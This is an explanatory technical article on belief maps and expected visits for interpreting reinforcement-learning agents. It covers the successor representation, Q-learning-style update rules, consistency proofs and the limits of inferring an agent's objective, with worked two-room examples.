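# Showing people what a learning agent is trying to achieve: belief maps and expected visits

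## Expected visits, value and the observer's task

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by reward. After each action, the agent's surroundings change and it receives a reward, a number that scores the step. Over many repetitions, the agent learns to choose actions that bring in more reward. Agents trained this way play board games and steer robot arms. Training produces a table or a neural network full of numbers. These numbers are good for choosing actions, but it is hard for a person to tell from them what the agent is trying to achieve.

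Many methods for explaining such agents show what drove the latest choice, for example by highlighting part of the screen. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, proposed showing the future the agent expects. Their display, the belief map, shows which situations the agent expects to pass through if it takes a given action, and how often. "Expects" is shorthand for an average, since the agent's estimate of future reward averages over possible futures and the belief map is the matching average over situations. The numbers in the map are a learned version of an older quantity, the expected visits, and most of what one can claim for these displays depends on how expected visits relate to reward.

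### States, actions, rewards and discounting

A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, such as the room a robot stands in or the cards on a table. It must be complete enough that knowing the past would add nothing. An *action* is a choice available in that state. After an action, the environment moves to a new state, possibly at random. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The *reward* is a number that scores each step. Mathematicians call this setup a Markov decision process.

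The agent tries to maximise the sum of all its rewards from now on, usually with later rewards given less weight. The *discount factor*, written γ, lies between 0 and 1, and a reward that arrives *t* steps from now is multiplied by γ to the power *t*. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an agent with γ = 0.99 and a single final reward of 1. Reaching it in 15 steps is worth 0.86 and in 17 steps 0.84, so the agent slightly prefers the quicker route. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and the agent would have no reason to cross an empty corridor to reach a prize. If γ is below 1 and rewards are limited in size, the sum stays finite even in a task that never ends.

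Another way to read γ is more helpful for counting visits. Murphy says discounting reflects an assumption that the interaction has a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step. If γ = 0.9, this is like throwing a ten-sided die after every action and stopping the run whenever a zero comes up. The run survives one throw with probability 0.9 and two throws with probability 0.81, which are the weights that discounting puts on rewards one and two steps ahead. So instead of shrinking the rewards, one can keep them at full size and treat the run as one that may end at any step.

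The last piece of vocabulary is the *Q-value*, the agent's estimate of the total discounted reward that follows from taking a given action in a given state. For a fixed policy π the exact quantity that it estimates is

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots \mid \text{start in } s,\ \text{take } a,\ \text{then follow } \pi\,\right],$$

where *r* with a subscript is the reward at that step and the symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over everything that chance might do. Many agents keep one Q-value for each action in each state and, once trained, simply take the action with the largest.

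### From visits to value

Expected visits answer a different question about the same future. Start in state *s*, take action *a*, and follow the policy from then on. Each time the agent takes some action *b* in some state *x*, add a mark, worth 1 if it happens at once, γ if it happens one step later, γ² after two steps, and so on. The average total of those marks is the expected visits to the pair (*x*, *b*):

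$$M^{\pi}(x,b \mid s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbf{1}\{S_t=x,\,A_t=b\}\;\middle|\;S_0=s,\,A_0=a\right].$$

The bold 1 equals one when the agent is in *x* taking *b* at time *t* and zero otherwise. On the die-throwing reading, *M* is the average number of times the agent takes *b* in *x* before the run ends, so the description needs no separate discount.

These numbers can exceed 1 because an agent can return to the same place, so they are not probabilities. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the idea across machine learning and neuroscience, gives the example of a small maze. If the agent moves at random, a square near its starting point has 5.97 expected visits, while a square on the shortest path to the goal has 0.16. Under the best policy in the same maze, the square on the path rises to 0.66 and squares off the path drop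 to zero. Expected visits always depend on the policy, and changing the policy can change all of them.

Now for the connection with reward. Suppose that every state–action pair has a fixed reward *r*(*x*, *b*). The Q-value adds up rewards in order of time: what does this moment pay, what does the next one pay? But one can sort the same total by place, asking of each pair how often it comes up and what it pays each time. A shopper can check a bill either way, by adding prices as the items go past or by multiplying the quantity of each item by its price. In symbols, the reward at time *t* equals the sum, over all pairs, of *r*(*x*, *b*) times the indicator that the pair occurs at *t*. Putting that into the definition of Q and swapping the order of the sums gives

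$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{x,b} M^{\pi}(x,b \mid s,a)\; r(x,b).$$

DeepMind's *The hippocampus as a 'predictive map'* explains that value can be calculated by estimating the immediate reward in each state, weighting it by how often the agent expects to be there, and adding up the results. Combining rewards and expected visits this way involves no approximation, as long as the policy stays fixed and the rewards simply add.

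Visits can also be defined recursively. The visits that follow from a pair are one visit to the pair itself, plus γ times the average visits that follow from the next pair. Q-values have the same recursive form, with the immediate reward in place of the one visit. An agent can therefore learn both with nearly the same procedure, and the belief map's learning rule relies on this.

### A hall with two rooms

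In a small example, the agent starts in the hall of a building. Going left takes it through corridor L to room G1, and going right takes it through corridor R to room G2. In either room, it acts once, receives a reward of 2 for that action, and the episode ends. All other rewards are zero, and the discount factor is 0.9.

The visits are easiest to work out backwards. From G1, the only visit left is to G1 itself, so the count is 1. From corridor L, the counts are 1 for the corridor and 0.9 for G1. From the hall, going left, the counts are 1 for the hall, 0.9 for corridor L and 0.81 for G1.

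| State and action | Reward | Expected visits after going left | Expected visits after going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, go left | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Corridor L, walk on | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Room G1, act | 2 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Hall, go right | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Corridor R, walk on | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Room G2, act | 2 | 0 | 0.81 |
| **Visits × rewards, summed** | | **1.62** | **1.62** |

Both actions have a Q-value of 1.62, so a person who sees only the Q-values cannot tell that the actions lead to opposite ends of the building. The columns of visits show the difference, since no pair has a non-zero entry in both. Yau and colleagues use a similar forked layout to argue that a value estimate alone does not show the route behind it.

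The expected visit counts depend on where counting starts. The table follows Yau and colleagues in counting the present pair as a full visit. Carvalho and colleagues start at the next state and attach rewards to states on arrival. By their convention, going left gives corridor L a count of 1 and room G1 a count of 0.9, so a reward of 2 for arriving in G1 makes the action worth 1.8. Both conventions are valid, but multiplying visit counts from one by rewards from the other gives the wrong value.

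These tables are easier to misread when chance affects where the agent goes. Suppose the floor of the hall is slippery, so that an agent which goes left slides into corridor R one time in five. The expected visits after going left become 0.72 for corridor L and 0.648 for G1, with 0.18 for corridor R and 0.162 for G2. The Q-value is still 1.62. No single run passes through both rooms, but someone new to the table might well imagine an agent that visits the whole building. Expected visits add alternative futures together, so they lose the information about which state follows which. An agent hardly needs that information to compute values, but a person trying to follow a plan may.

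### From the successor representation to successor features

This work began as a way to help agents generalize, not as a way to explain them. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, asked how an agent should apply what it has learned in one state to another. He proposed that an agent should treat two states similarly when similar states follow them, so a good description of a state describes its successors. The *successor representation* gives each state a row of numbers, the predicted future occurrence of every state under a fixed policy. Dayan showed that temporal-difference learning, which improves a guess by comparing it with a slightly later guess, can learn these rows, and he illustrated this with a navigation task. In the two-room building, corridors L and R both have a value of 1.8, so their values don't distinguish them, but their rows do, because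 the only successor they share is the end of the episode.

Storing expected visits is also useful because it separates what the environment does from the rewards the designers set. If the reward in G1 rises from 2 to 3, an agent with stored visits multiplies them by the new reward and gets 0.81 × 3 = 2.43 for going left, without taking a step. An agent that stores only Q-values has to learn the change through further experience. But if a builder walls off corridor L, the stored visits are wrong and the agent must learn them again. Carvalho and colleagues also point out that the stored visits describe the old policy, and a new reward may call for a new policy. This problem doesn't arise in the two-room building only because the agent has no choices left once it leaves the hall.

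A table with an entry for every state is hopeless when there are millions of states, or a continuum of them. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced states by features. Describe each step by a short list of numbers φ, and suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of them, φ · **w**. The expected discounted total of each feature, ψ, is the *successor feature*, and the same rearrangement as before gives

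$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\psi^{\pi}(s,a)\cdot \mathbf{w}.$$

They give the example of an animal for which food and water matter more or less as it grows hungry or thirsty. These changes alter the weights but not the features. If there is one feature for every possible transition, equal to 1 when that transition happens and 0 otherwise, then ψ is the discounted count of transitions, and the older table is a special case.

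Barreto and colleagues also observe that only the transitions with non-zero reward matter for computing values. For the two-room building, two features would be enough, one for acting in G1 and one for acting in G2. Going left would then have the successor features (0.81, 0) and going right (0, 0.81). This summary is compact for an agent, but it omits the corridors, so it wouldn't show a person the route. If the two features are instead "in a corridor" and "in a reward room", both actions have the successor features (0.9, 0.81). The weights (0, 2) still give the correct value of 1.62, but the successor features no longer distinguish left from right. A display built on features can show only the distinctions those features make, and correct values are no evidence that the features are the ones a viewer needs.

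Yau and colleagues acknowledge that belief maps are related to the successor representation, but their purpose is different. They want to show people the expected visits that underlie a particular agent's Q-values, and they learn the visits alongside the Q-values so that the two agree.

### What the agent was trained on, what it pursues and what it expects

It is tempting to describe such a display as a picture of the agent's goal. That runs together several things that can come apart.

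The *training reward* is the function the designers wrote down: 2 for acting in G1 or G2, nothing elsewhere. The *learned objective* is what the trained agent in fact pursues. Good scores in training are weak evidence that the two are the same, because training only tests behaviour in the situations that happen to arise there. Suppose the agent works from camera images, and a lamp stands in each of the two rooms throughout training. An agent that heads for the rooms and an agent that heads for lamps would earn the same reward and make the same visits. Only when somebody carries a lamp out into a corridor would their behaviour differ. (The lamp is an invented case, and how often trained agents go astray like this is an empirical matter that the arithmetic of visits cannot settle.)

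The outcomes the agent expects are different again. They are the visits behind its Q-values, and they can be wrong. If the door to corridor L is locked after training, the stored visits for going left remain 1, 0.9 and 0.81. Forward simulation, which means running the trained agent and recording where it goes, would show it standing in the hall. Yau and colleagues say that their maps show what the agent learned in training, not how it behaves at test time. They list several reasons why the two may differ, including randomness in the environment, differences between the training and test environments, and systematic biases in the learning method. An engineer looking for a fault may find this difference the most useful information on the screen, but it is a defect for a passenger who wants to know where the vehicle will go next.

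Nor is everything the agent expects something it is after. The agent expects to visit corridor L because the corridor is on the way.

### What an observer has to supply

To support the idea that people want explanations in terms of expected outcomes, Yau and colleagues appeal to psychology, crediting Bertram Malle with an estimate that around 70% of everyday explanations are "intent-based". Malle's own account, in *Folk Theory of Mind* (2005), is slightly different and centres on reasons. When people regard behaviour as intentional, they explain it by the agent's reasons in about 80% of cases. The remaining explanations cite either the background of those reasons (she is a friendly person) or whatever made the action possible (she had practised all week). For unintentional behaviour, people cite plain causes.

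A reason, in this account, is chiefly a belief or desire in light of which someone formed an intention. According to Malle, people can desire anything, including other people's actions, but they intend only their own actions, usually after some reasoning and with some commitment to carrying them out. Malle, Knobe and Nelson, in *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior*, give the example of a person who goes running because she wants to be in better shape and thinks that running will get her there. Being in better shape is the goal she desires, and her belief connects running to it. A reason also depends on the agent's point of view. If a woman rushes off because she thinks she is late for class, that belief explains her rushing even if she has plenty of time.

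Set beside the identity, this gives a fairly exact picture of what a map of expected visits offers and what it leaves out. The visits correspond to the belief: if the agent goes left, it will pass through corridor L and end up in G1. Like the belief about being late, they can be mistaken and still account for the choice. The rewards correspond to the desire. A Q-value multiplies the two and adds up the results, and the display shows only the visits. So "intended outcomes", the phrase Yau and colleagues use, promises somewhat more than the numbers contain. The person looking at the map has to provide the desire. (Malle's percentages also concern how people explain other people. That the same habits serve them well with a learning program is a reasonable guess, and it needs its own test.)

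In the two-room building, the observer would see three shaded squares: the hall at 1, corridor L at 0.9 and G1 at 0.81. The observer can easily see where the agent expects to go, but still has to infer why. The shading can mislead here, because on a direct route the discount makes the destination the faintest square. Someone who took the most strongly shaded square for the goal would pick the hall. Even a careful observer couldn't tell which square carries the reward, because a reward of 1.8 for walking through corridor L, with nothing for acting in G1, would produce the same three squares and the same Q-value of 1.62.

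A display of this kind can therefore succeed in one respect and fail in another. One can check by multiplication whether its entries match the agent's Q-values. Whether those entries contain enough information to identify the objective is a mathematical question about how many different rewards fit the same visits. To learn whether people who look at the display name the right objective, one has to show it to them and ask.

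## How a belief map is learned and what is proved about it

Yau and colleagues call a belief map *consistent* if, for every state and action, its entries times the rewards add up to the Q-value. They proved that a map can stay consistent throughout training, even early on, when the Q-values are badly wrong. To keep it consistent, they correct the map every time the agent corrects a Q-value, using the same piece of experience and the same arithmetic.

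### The two update rules

The basic version of the method works with *Q-learning*, a standard procedure that needs no model of the environment. Suppose the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, receives reward *r* and arrives in state *s′*. It then adjusts a single number:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[\,r+\gamma \max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right].$$

The first two terms in the brackets form a new estimate, the *target*. It is the reward just received plus the agent's current estimate of the discounted value of the best action in the new state. Subtracting the old estimate from the target gives the error. The *learning rate* α, a number between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of the error the agent corrects in each update. With α = 0.5, the Q-value moves halfway to the target.

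The belief map, written *H*, has a rule of the same shape:

$$H(s,a)\leftarrow H(s,a)+\alpha\left[\,\mathbf{1}_{s,a}+\gamma\, H(s',a^{*})-H(s,a)\right],\qquad a^{*}=\arg\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

Here *H*(*s*, *a*) is a whole table, with one entry for every state–action pair that might come up later. The bold 1 is a table of the same size that has a 1 at the present pair and 0 everywhere else. It stands where the reward stood, and it counts the present visit. The action *a*\* is the one with the highest Q-value in the new state, so it is also the action whose value went into the Q-learning target. In words, the agent looks up the map it has stored for its preferred next action, shrinks it by γ, adds the present visit, and moves the old map part of the way towards the result. (The rule as printed in the paper has a misplaced bracket. The paper's proof uses the form given here.)

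The map does not affect the Q-values, although they affect the map by determining *a*\*. An agent therefore chooses the same actions and learns the same values with a belief map as without one.

A belief map's entry for acting in room G1 changes as a Q-value would if acting in G1 gave a reward of 1 and everything else gave 0, except that the next action still comes from the real Q-values. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) therefore groups belief maps with *generalised value functions*, which predict the discounted total of some chosen quantity other than reward.

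A belief map takes extra memory because its number of entries is the square of the number of state–action pairs. The two-room building has six such pairs, so the agent stores 36 map entries in addition to six Q-values. A task with 3,000 pairs needs nine million entries. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, pointed out that the extra memory and computation can be substantial.

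### Two passes through the left branch

This example uses the building from before, with γ = 0.9, α = 0.5, a reward of 2 for acting in G1 and no other reward on the left side. Every entry starts at zero. The agent goes from the hall through corridor L to G1 twice, updating each pair as it goes.

The first pass starts with the hall. The reward and the stored value of corridor L are both zero, so the Q-value for going left stays at zero. The map for going left gains only half a visit to the hall itself, because the map for corridor L is still empty. The corridor's update works the same way. In G1 the agent receives a reward of 2, so the Q-value moves halfway from 0 to 2 and becomes 1, and the map gains half a visit to G1.

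On the second pass, corridor L still has a value of zero when the agent updates the hall, so the hall's Q-value stays at zero. But the corridor's map now contains half a visit to the corridor itself, so the hall's map for going left gains 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225 expected visits to the corridor. When the agent reaches the corridor, G1 has a Q-value of 1 and a map entry of 0.5. The corridor's Q-value becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.45, and its map gains 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225 expected visits to G1.

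| Pass | Pair updated | Q-value | Visits to hall | Visits to corridor L | Visits to G1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hall, go left | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Corridor L, walk on | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | Room G1, act | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Hall, go left | 0 | 0.75 | 0.225 | 0 |
| 2 | Corridor L, walk on | 0.45 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.225 |
| 2 | Room G1, act | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |

Only G1 gives a reward, so in each row the last column times 2 should equal the Q-value. For corridor L after the second pass, 0.225 × 2 = 0.45. A third pass would give going left its first nonzero expected visits to G1, 0.10125, and a Q-value of 0.2025. With more passes, the hall's map approaches the exact visits of 1, 0.9 and 0.81, and its Q-value approaches 1.62.

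After two passes the agent has stood in G1 twice, yet its map for going left doesn't show G1 at all. This matches the Q-value, which is still zero because the updates have not yet carried the reward back that far. The agent is certainly in the hall, but the hall's entry is only 0.75 because it started at zero and the agent has corrected it only twice, so the entry is not the probability of being there. In a task where the agent can't return to a pair within the same run, that pair's entry in its own map goes 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, so with a fixed learning rate one can calculate from it how often the agent has tried the action. An entirely empty map means that the agent has never tried the action.

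### Why the check always works

The proof is by induction: show that the match holds at the start, then show that no update can break it. Write *H*(*s*, *a*) · *R* for the sum of the map's entries times the rewards. Before training, every Q-value and every map entry is zero, so the two sides agree. Now suppose they agree before some update. The update changes the map for one pair only, and the new product is

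$$H_{\text{new}}(s,a)\cdot R=(1-\alpha)\,H(s,a)\cdot R+\alpha\left[\mathbf{1}_{s,a}\cdot R+\gamma\,H(s',a^{*})\cdot R\right].$$

One can replace each of the three products on the right. *H*(*s*, *a*) · *R* equals the old *Q*(*s*, *a*), by assumption. The bold 1 picks out a single entry of the reward table, which is the reward *r* that the agent has just received. And *H*(*s′*, *a*\*) · *R* equals *Q*(*s′*, *a*\*), again by assumption, which is the highest Q-value in *s′* because that is how the agent picked *a*\*. This leaves

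$$H_{\text{new}}(s,a)\cdot R=(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right],$$

and the right-hand side is the Q-learning update. So the two sides still agree. (The printed proof drops a γ in its third line, which doesn't affect the result.)

The first step of the proof relies on the map and the Q-values both starting at zero. If the map entry for G1 started at 1 while its Q-value started at 0, the map times the rewards would be 2 too high. Each update in G1 would halve the gap, to 1 and then 0.5, and Yau and colleagues note that a randomly initialised map still converges to the true visits. Zero is the simplest choice, but a closely related theorem in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) allows any starting values, as long as the starting visits times the rewards equal the starting Q-values. A designer who starts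 all Q-values at 2 to encourage exploration could begin with a map that has one visit to G1 from everywhere. The check would hold from the first step, but the early maps would show a good deal of G1 only because of the designer's choice.

The proof also requires that a given state and action always produce the same reward. Suppose instead that acting in G1 gives a reward of 0 or 4 with equal probability, and that the reward table contains the average, 2. If the first visit gives 4, the Q-value becomes 2, but multiplying the half visit in the map by 2 gives only 1, because the Q-value was updated with the reward received and the map records only the visit. A designer can avoid this by making each outcome a separate state with a fixed reward, as Yau and colleagues did for their blackjack agent by adding states for the ways a hand can end.

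Consistency alone establishes rather little, because it is one equation for each map, and a map has many entries. Suppose a bug swaps G1 and G2 whenever the program draws or stores a map. Both rooms give a reward of 2, so 0.81 visits to the wrong room still give 1.62, and the check passes even though the map shows visits at the wrong end of the building. Yau and colleagues confirmed numerically that the products match in each of their test environments. This is a useful test of the code, but a match alone doesn't show that the visits are in the right places.

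However, the induction proves more than the theorem states, because it never uses the sizes of the rewards. If a second table of Q-values were learned from the same experience with different rewards, while the original Q-values still chose *a*\*, the same map would match that table too. When the second set of rewards is 1 for a single pair and 0 elsewhere, the match determines the map's entry for that pair. Since this works for every pair, only one map can match for all possible rewards, and the update rule produces it. The swapped map would fail the check with a reward of 3 in G1 and 2 in G2. Trying several sets of rewards is therefore a much stricter test of an implementation than using the training reward alone.

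These results don't guarantee that the map is accurate. If the Q-values are wrong, a consistent map has matching errors, as it should, because it is meant to show what the agent believes.

### Whole episodes and paired tables

Q-learning builds each estimate partly from other estimates, so information about G1 travels back only one step per pass. *Monte Carlo* methods update only after the episode ends, using the rewards the agent actually received. The target for the Q-value at a given step is the discounted sum of the rewards from that step on. For the map, Yau and colleagues instead use the discounted sum of the agent's visits from that step on.

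After one pass, the map for going left has entries of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.405, each half of its exact value, and the Q-value is 0.81. After two passes, the entries are 0.75, 0.675 and 0.6075. They are in the right proportions from the first pass, unlike those of the Q-learning map at the same stage. The proof is also shorter because the target contains no other estimates. Multiplying the observed visits by the rewards and summing gives the same total as adding up the observed rewards in the order they arrived.

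*Double Q-learning* takes slightly more care. Ordinary Q-learning tends to overestimate, because the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. Double Q-learning counters this with two tables, A and B. When the agent updates A, it uses A to pick the best next action but takes the value of that action from B, and at other times it swaps the roles. Each table then needs its own map, and the maps have to borrow from each other in the same pattern:

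$$H_A(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,H_A(s,a)+\alpha\left[\mathbf{1}_{s,a}+\gamma\,H_B(s',a^{*})\right],\qquad a^{*}=\arg\max_{a'}Q_A(s',a').$$

The induction now assumes that both maps match their own tables. Multiplying map B by the rewards then gives the value from table B that was used to update table A, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. If map A were updated from its own entries instead of map B's, it would generally stop matching table A once the two tables differed. An agent that acts on the average of the two Q-values can use the average of the two maps, since averaging preserves the match.

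### Why neural networks lose the guarantee

For larger tasks, deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network. The network takes a state and outputs Q-values, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the error on stored experience. Yau and colleagues train a second network the same way to output the map. If states and actions are discrete, this network can have one output for each entry in the map. If they are continuous, either the network must estimate a density or the designer must first group the states into clusters.

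The paper gives random initialisation as the reason the theorem no longer applies. Two networks with random weights give unrelated outputs before training begins, so the base case of the induction fails. But careful initialisation would not fix the proof, because the inductive step fails too. While one entry of a table can be changed without affecting the others, changing a network's weights alters its output for many states at once, by amounts that depend on what its inner layers have learned to detect. The value network and the map network learn from different errors, so they diverge even when they are trained on the same experience.

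The 2019 theorem on successor features extends the guarantee beyond tables to estimates that are weighted sums of fixed features. A table is the special case with one feature per pair. Values and visits stay matched if both use the same features, the features can express the reward exactly, and both learn from the same run with the same rule for the next action. The guarantee does not cover features that are themselves being learned. Even where it applies, both estimates may fail to converge to a good solution, in which case they fail together and still match.

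For deep networks, the match is only approximate. It would be exact if both networks fully satisfied their own rules, but small errors can build up. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the map network's one-step error, converted into reward, never differs from the value network's by more than 0.02. The gap between map and value in one state is then at most 0.02 plus 0.9 times the largest gap in the states that follow. The largest possible gap is therefore 0.02 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.2, ten times the one-step difference. At γ = 0.99, it would be a hundred times.

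Another approach is to compute the Q-values from the visits, so that the two always match. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) follows earlier work in doing this. Its networks learn successor features and reward weights, and the Q-value is the product of the two. The designer has to build the agent this way from the start, whereas Yau and colleagues wanted to explain an existing kind of agent without changing what it learns.

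### What Q-values alone leave open

Yau and colleagues argue that this bookkeeping is necessary because the map can't be worked out from a finished agent's Q-values. In their example, each run has two moves and no discounting. The first move leads to an upper or a lower position and gives no reward. From the upper position, moving up gives a reward of 2 and moving down gives 1. From the lower position, the rewards are reversed. Up-up and down-down are therefore equally good routes, and the starting position has a value of 2 whichever one the agent follows. An observer who sees only that value can't tell which end the agent expects to reach.

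The argument can be made stronger by assuming that the observer has every Q-value. In this version, the two-room building has a porch in front, and each run begins with a step from the porch into the hall. That step has a Q-value of 0.9 × 1.62 = 1.458. One agent breaks the tie in the hall by going left, so its map for the porch has 0.729 visits to G1. Another agent goes right, so its map has 0.729 visits to G2 instead. The two agents have identical Q-values throughout. Any method that takes only Q-values as input must therefore give them the same map, which is wrong for at least one of them.

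With a tie of this sort, even the belief map may not show the agent's next route. If an agent has long gone left and then happens to break the tie to the right during one update, a learning rate of 0.5 leaves the porch's map split evenly between the two rooms. The map is still consistent, since both rooms are worth the same, but it shows a mixture of past choices.

The published theorem is much broader than its example. Yau and colleagues state that an explanation after training is "not possible" in *any* task with more than one optimal policy. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that a single counterexample shows only that recovery is not always possible. Yau and colleagues agreed that it sometimes is, and added that for any given agent there is trivially an explainer that is correct for that agent alone, but they did not change the theorem's wording. The abstract is easier to defend because it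 rules out "general methods", which can be read as methods that work for every agent.

The reviewer was right, as the original two-room building shows. It has two optimal policies, left and right, but someone with the floor plan can work out the exact belief map for going left, because the agent has no choices after it leaves the hall. The same is true of the first moves in Yau and colleagues' example. Once the agent has moved up, an observer can tell from the Q-values of 2 and 1 that it will move up again. The observer cannot tell which of the tied first moves the agent will make.

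Removing the tie doesn't always make recovery possible, either. If the agent gets an extra reward of 0.1 for choosing left in the hall, left is worth 1.72 and right 1.62, so only one policy is optimal. In a second building, the corridors are crossed, and going left leads through corridor R to G2. Every Q-value is the same in both buildings, so someone with all the Q-values but no floor plan can't tell which room the agent expects to reach. Whether recovery is possible thus depends heavily on what the observer knows about the environment, which the theorem doesn't cover.

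A Q-value also loses information about when rewards arrive. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes a drone that can fly up to a chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-value is 3.26 for going up and 3.52 for going down. Each Q-value is the sum of a series of expected rewards, and one can't recover the series from the sum.

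In special cases, we can calculate expected visits from a Q-value. If only one state–action pair in the task has a nonzero reward, dividing the Q-value by that reward gives the expected visits to that pair. *Explainable robotic systems* (2020) similarly applies a numerical transformation to a robot's Q-values to estimate its probability of success. The paper compares this with a method that learns the probability during training and needs extra memory for it, much as a belief map does. The transformation may be enough for someone who wants to know whether the robot will succeed, but it doesn't show the robot's route.

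### Estimating visits after training

In practice, an engineer usually has more than the Q-values. They can simulate the finished policy in a copy of the environment, or calculate the expected visits directly from the transition probabilities. If they have enough recorded experience, they can also hold the policy fixed and learn its visits afterwards, since the learning rule doesn't require the policy to be changing. Ruggeri and colleagues, for instance, train their predictors on an agent that has already finished Q-learning, and prove that in the tabular case the predictions converge to the outcomes that the agent's policy produces. The value-ambiguity theorem doesn't rule out these methods, because they all use information that the Q-values lack.

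A belief map can explain an agent's value estimate when forward simulation cannot. In the slippery hall, an agent that goes left slides into corridor R one time in five. If G2 now gives no reward, the true value of going left is 0.648 × 2 = 1.296. But if the agent learned from a small, fixed store of experience in which nobody happened to slip, it will value going left at 1.62. Forward simulation gives 0.648 visits to G1, which correctly describes what the agent will do but doesn't explain the 1.62. The belief map gives 0.81 visits to G1 and none to corridor R, so an engineer can see that the agent's estimate leaves out the slipping.

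*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) proves that tabular Q-learning, when it samples from a fixed batch of experience, converges to the best values for an imaginary environment in which the chance of each transition is its frequency in the batch. If two of ten recorded attempts at an action slipped, the action slips 20% of the time in the imaginary environment, whatever the real chance is. If the batch contains no attempts at an action, that action keeps its initial value. A belief map learned from the same batch shows the expected visits in that imaginary environment. The paper defines the extrapolation error as the true value minus the batch value, which in this example is 1.296 − 1.62 = −0.324.

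An agent that learns as it goes has no fixed batch of experience, and its estimates lean towards recent events because each update multiplies the weight of earlier experiences by 1 − α. Yau and colleagues describe the map as a sum of past events, each weighted by how much it counted in learning the Q-values. With α = 0.5, once the corridor's own map has settled, a single slip puts at least 0.45 visits to corridor R in the map for going left, while the exact figure is 0.18. The map is then a poor forecast, but it shows why the Q-value has just dropped, since the same slip caused both changes.

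The two kinds of estimate differ because they use different experience; when they are calculated matters less. An engineer who saved every transition in order, along with the learning rate and how the agent broke ties, could replay the updates later and obtain exactly the same belief map. If training used a fixed batch and ran until the values settled, the batch and the final policy would be enough. But most agents overwrite old experience as they train, and fresh runs of the finished agent can't recover it. Towers and colleagues take an intermediate approach, retraining existing game-playing agents to predict separate future rewards, starting from the old agent's stored experience. The resulting predictions belong to the retrained agent.

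When an agent has learned from plenty of representative experience in an environment that hasn't changed, the two estimates converge and forward simulation is simpler. One reviewer asked what a belief map offers over forward simulation, and the summary of the reviews for the paper by Yau and colleagues calls the mismatch between the agent's model and the true environment "a major underlying assumption". In response, Yau and colleagues added a blackjack agent trained on a small and biased store of experience, whose belief map differs from its simulated behaviour. The NeurIPS reviewer accepted that such cases can be engineered and thought they probably occur in realistic settings too, but wanted more experiments before concluding that they do.

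## What a map of visits can reveal about an objective in principle

Suppose a belief map is accurate, and its viewer reads every number correctly and reasons perfectly. *Inverse reinforcement learning* addresses how much this viewer could conclude about the objective. Arora and Doshi (2018) describe it as modelling another agent's preferences from its observed behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning derives behaviour from rewards. Inferring rewards from behaviour is harder because many different rewards lead to the same behaviour.

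### Four rewards behind one map

In the two-room building, the hall gives no reward but has the highest count on the map for going left. Every run starts in the hall, so its count would be the same whatever the agent was trying to achieve.

A viewer who also has the Q-value of 1.62 knows that visits times rewards must add up to it:

$$1\cdot r_{\text{hall}}+0.9\,r_{L}+0.81\,r_{G1}=1.62.$$

One equation with three unknowns has infinitely many solutions. Here are four of them.

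| | Hall, go left | Corridor L, walk on | Room G1, act | Visits × rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.62 |
| Only the corridor pays | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.62 |
| Only the turn pays | 1.62 | 0 | 0 | 1.62 |
| The corridor costs, the room pays double | 0 | −1.8 | 4 | 1.62 |

If the rewards on the right-hand side of the building don't change, left and right remain tied in all four cases, so an agent that goes left acts optimally in each. Its map is also the same in each case, because changing the rewards affects expected visits only if it changes the policy.

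### When a reward makes a policy optimal

Write *d* with superscript π for the expected visits to each state–action pair from the start of a run under policy π. Multiplying these visits by the rewards gives the total that the policy can expect to earn. The policy is therefore optimal exactly when no other policy π′ has visits that earn more:

$$\sum_{x,b}\left[d^{\pi}(x,b)-d^{\pi'}(x,b)\right] r(x,b)\;\ge\;0\qquad\text{for every policy }\pi'.$$

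*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses this condition with all visits multiplied by 1 − γ, which doesn't affect the sign. In the two-room building, the only real choice is in the hall, so going left is optimal if the left-hand rewards, weighted by 1, 0.9 and 0.81, add up to at least as much as the right-hand ones. If a table of six rewards fails this test, reversing the sign of every entry makes it pass. Half of all possible reward tables therefore make going left optimal.

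Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. For rewards that depend only on the state, their condition compares the policy with one alternative action *a* at a time:

$$(\mathbf{P}_{\pi}-\mathbf{P}_{a})\,(\mathbf{I}-\gamma\mathbf{P}_{\pi})^{-1}\,\mathbf{r}\;\ge\;0.$$

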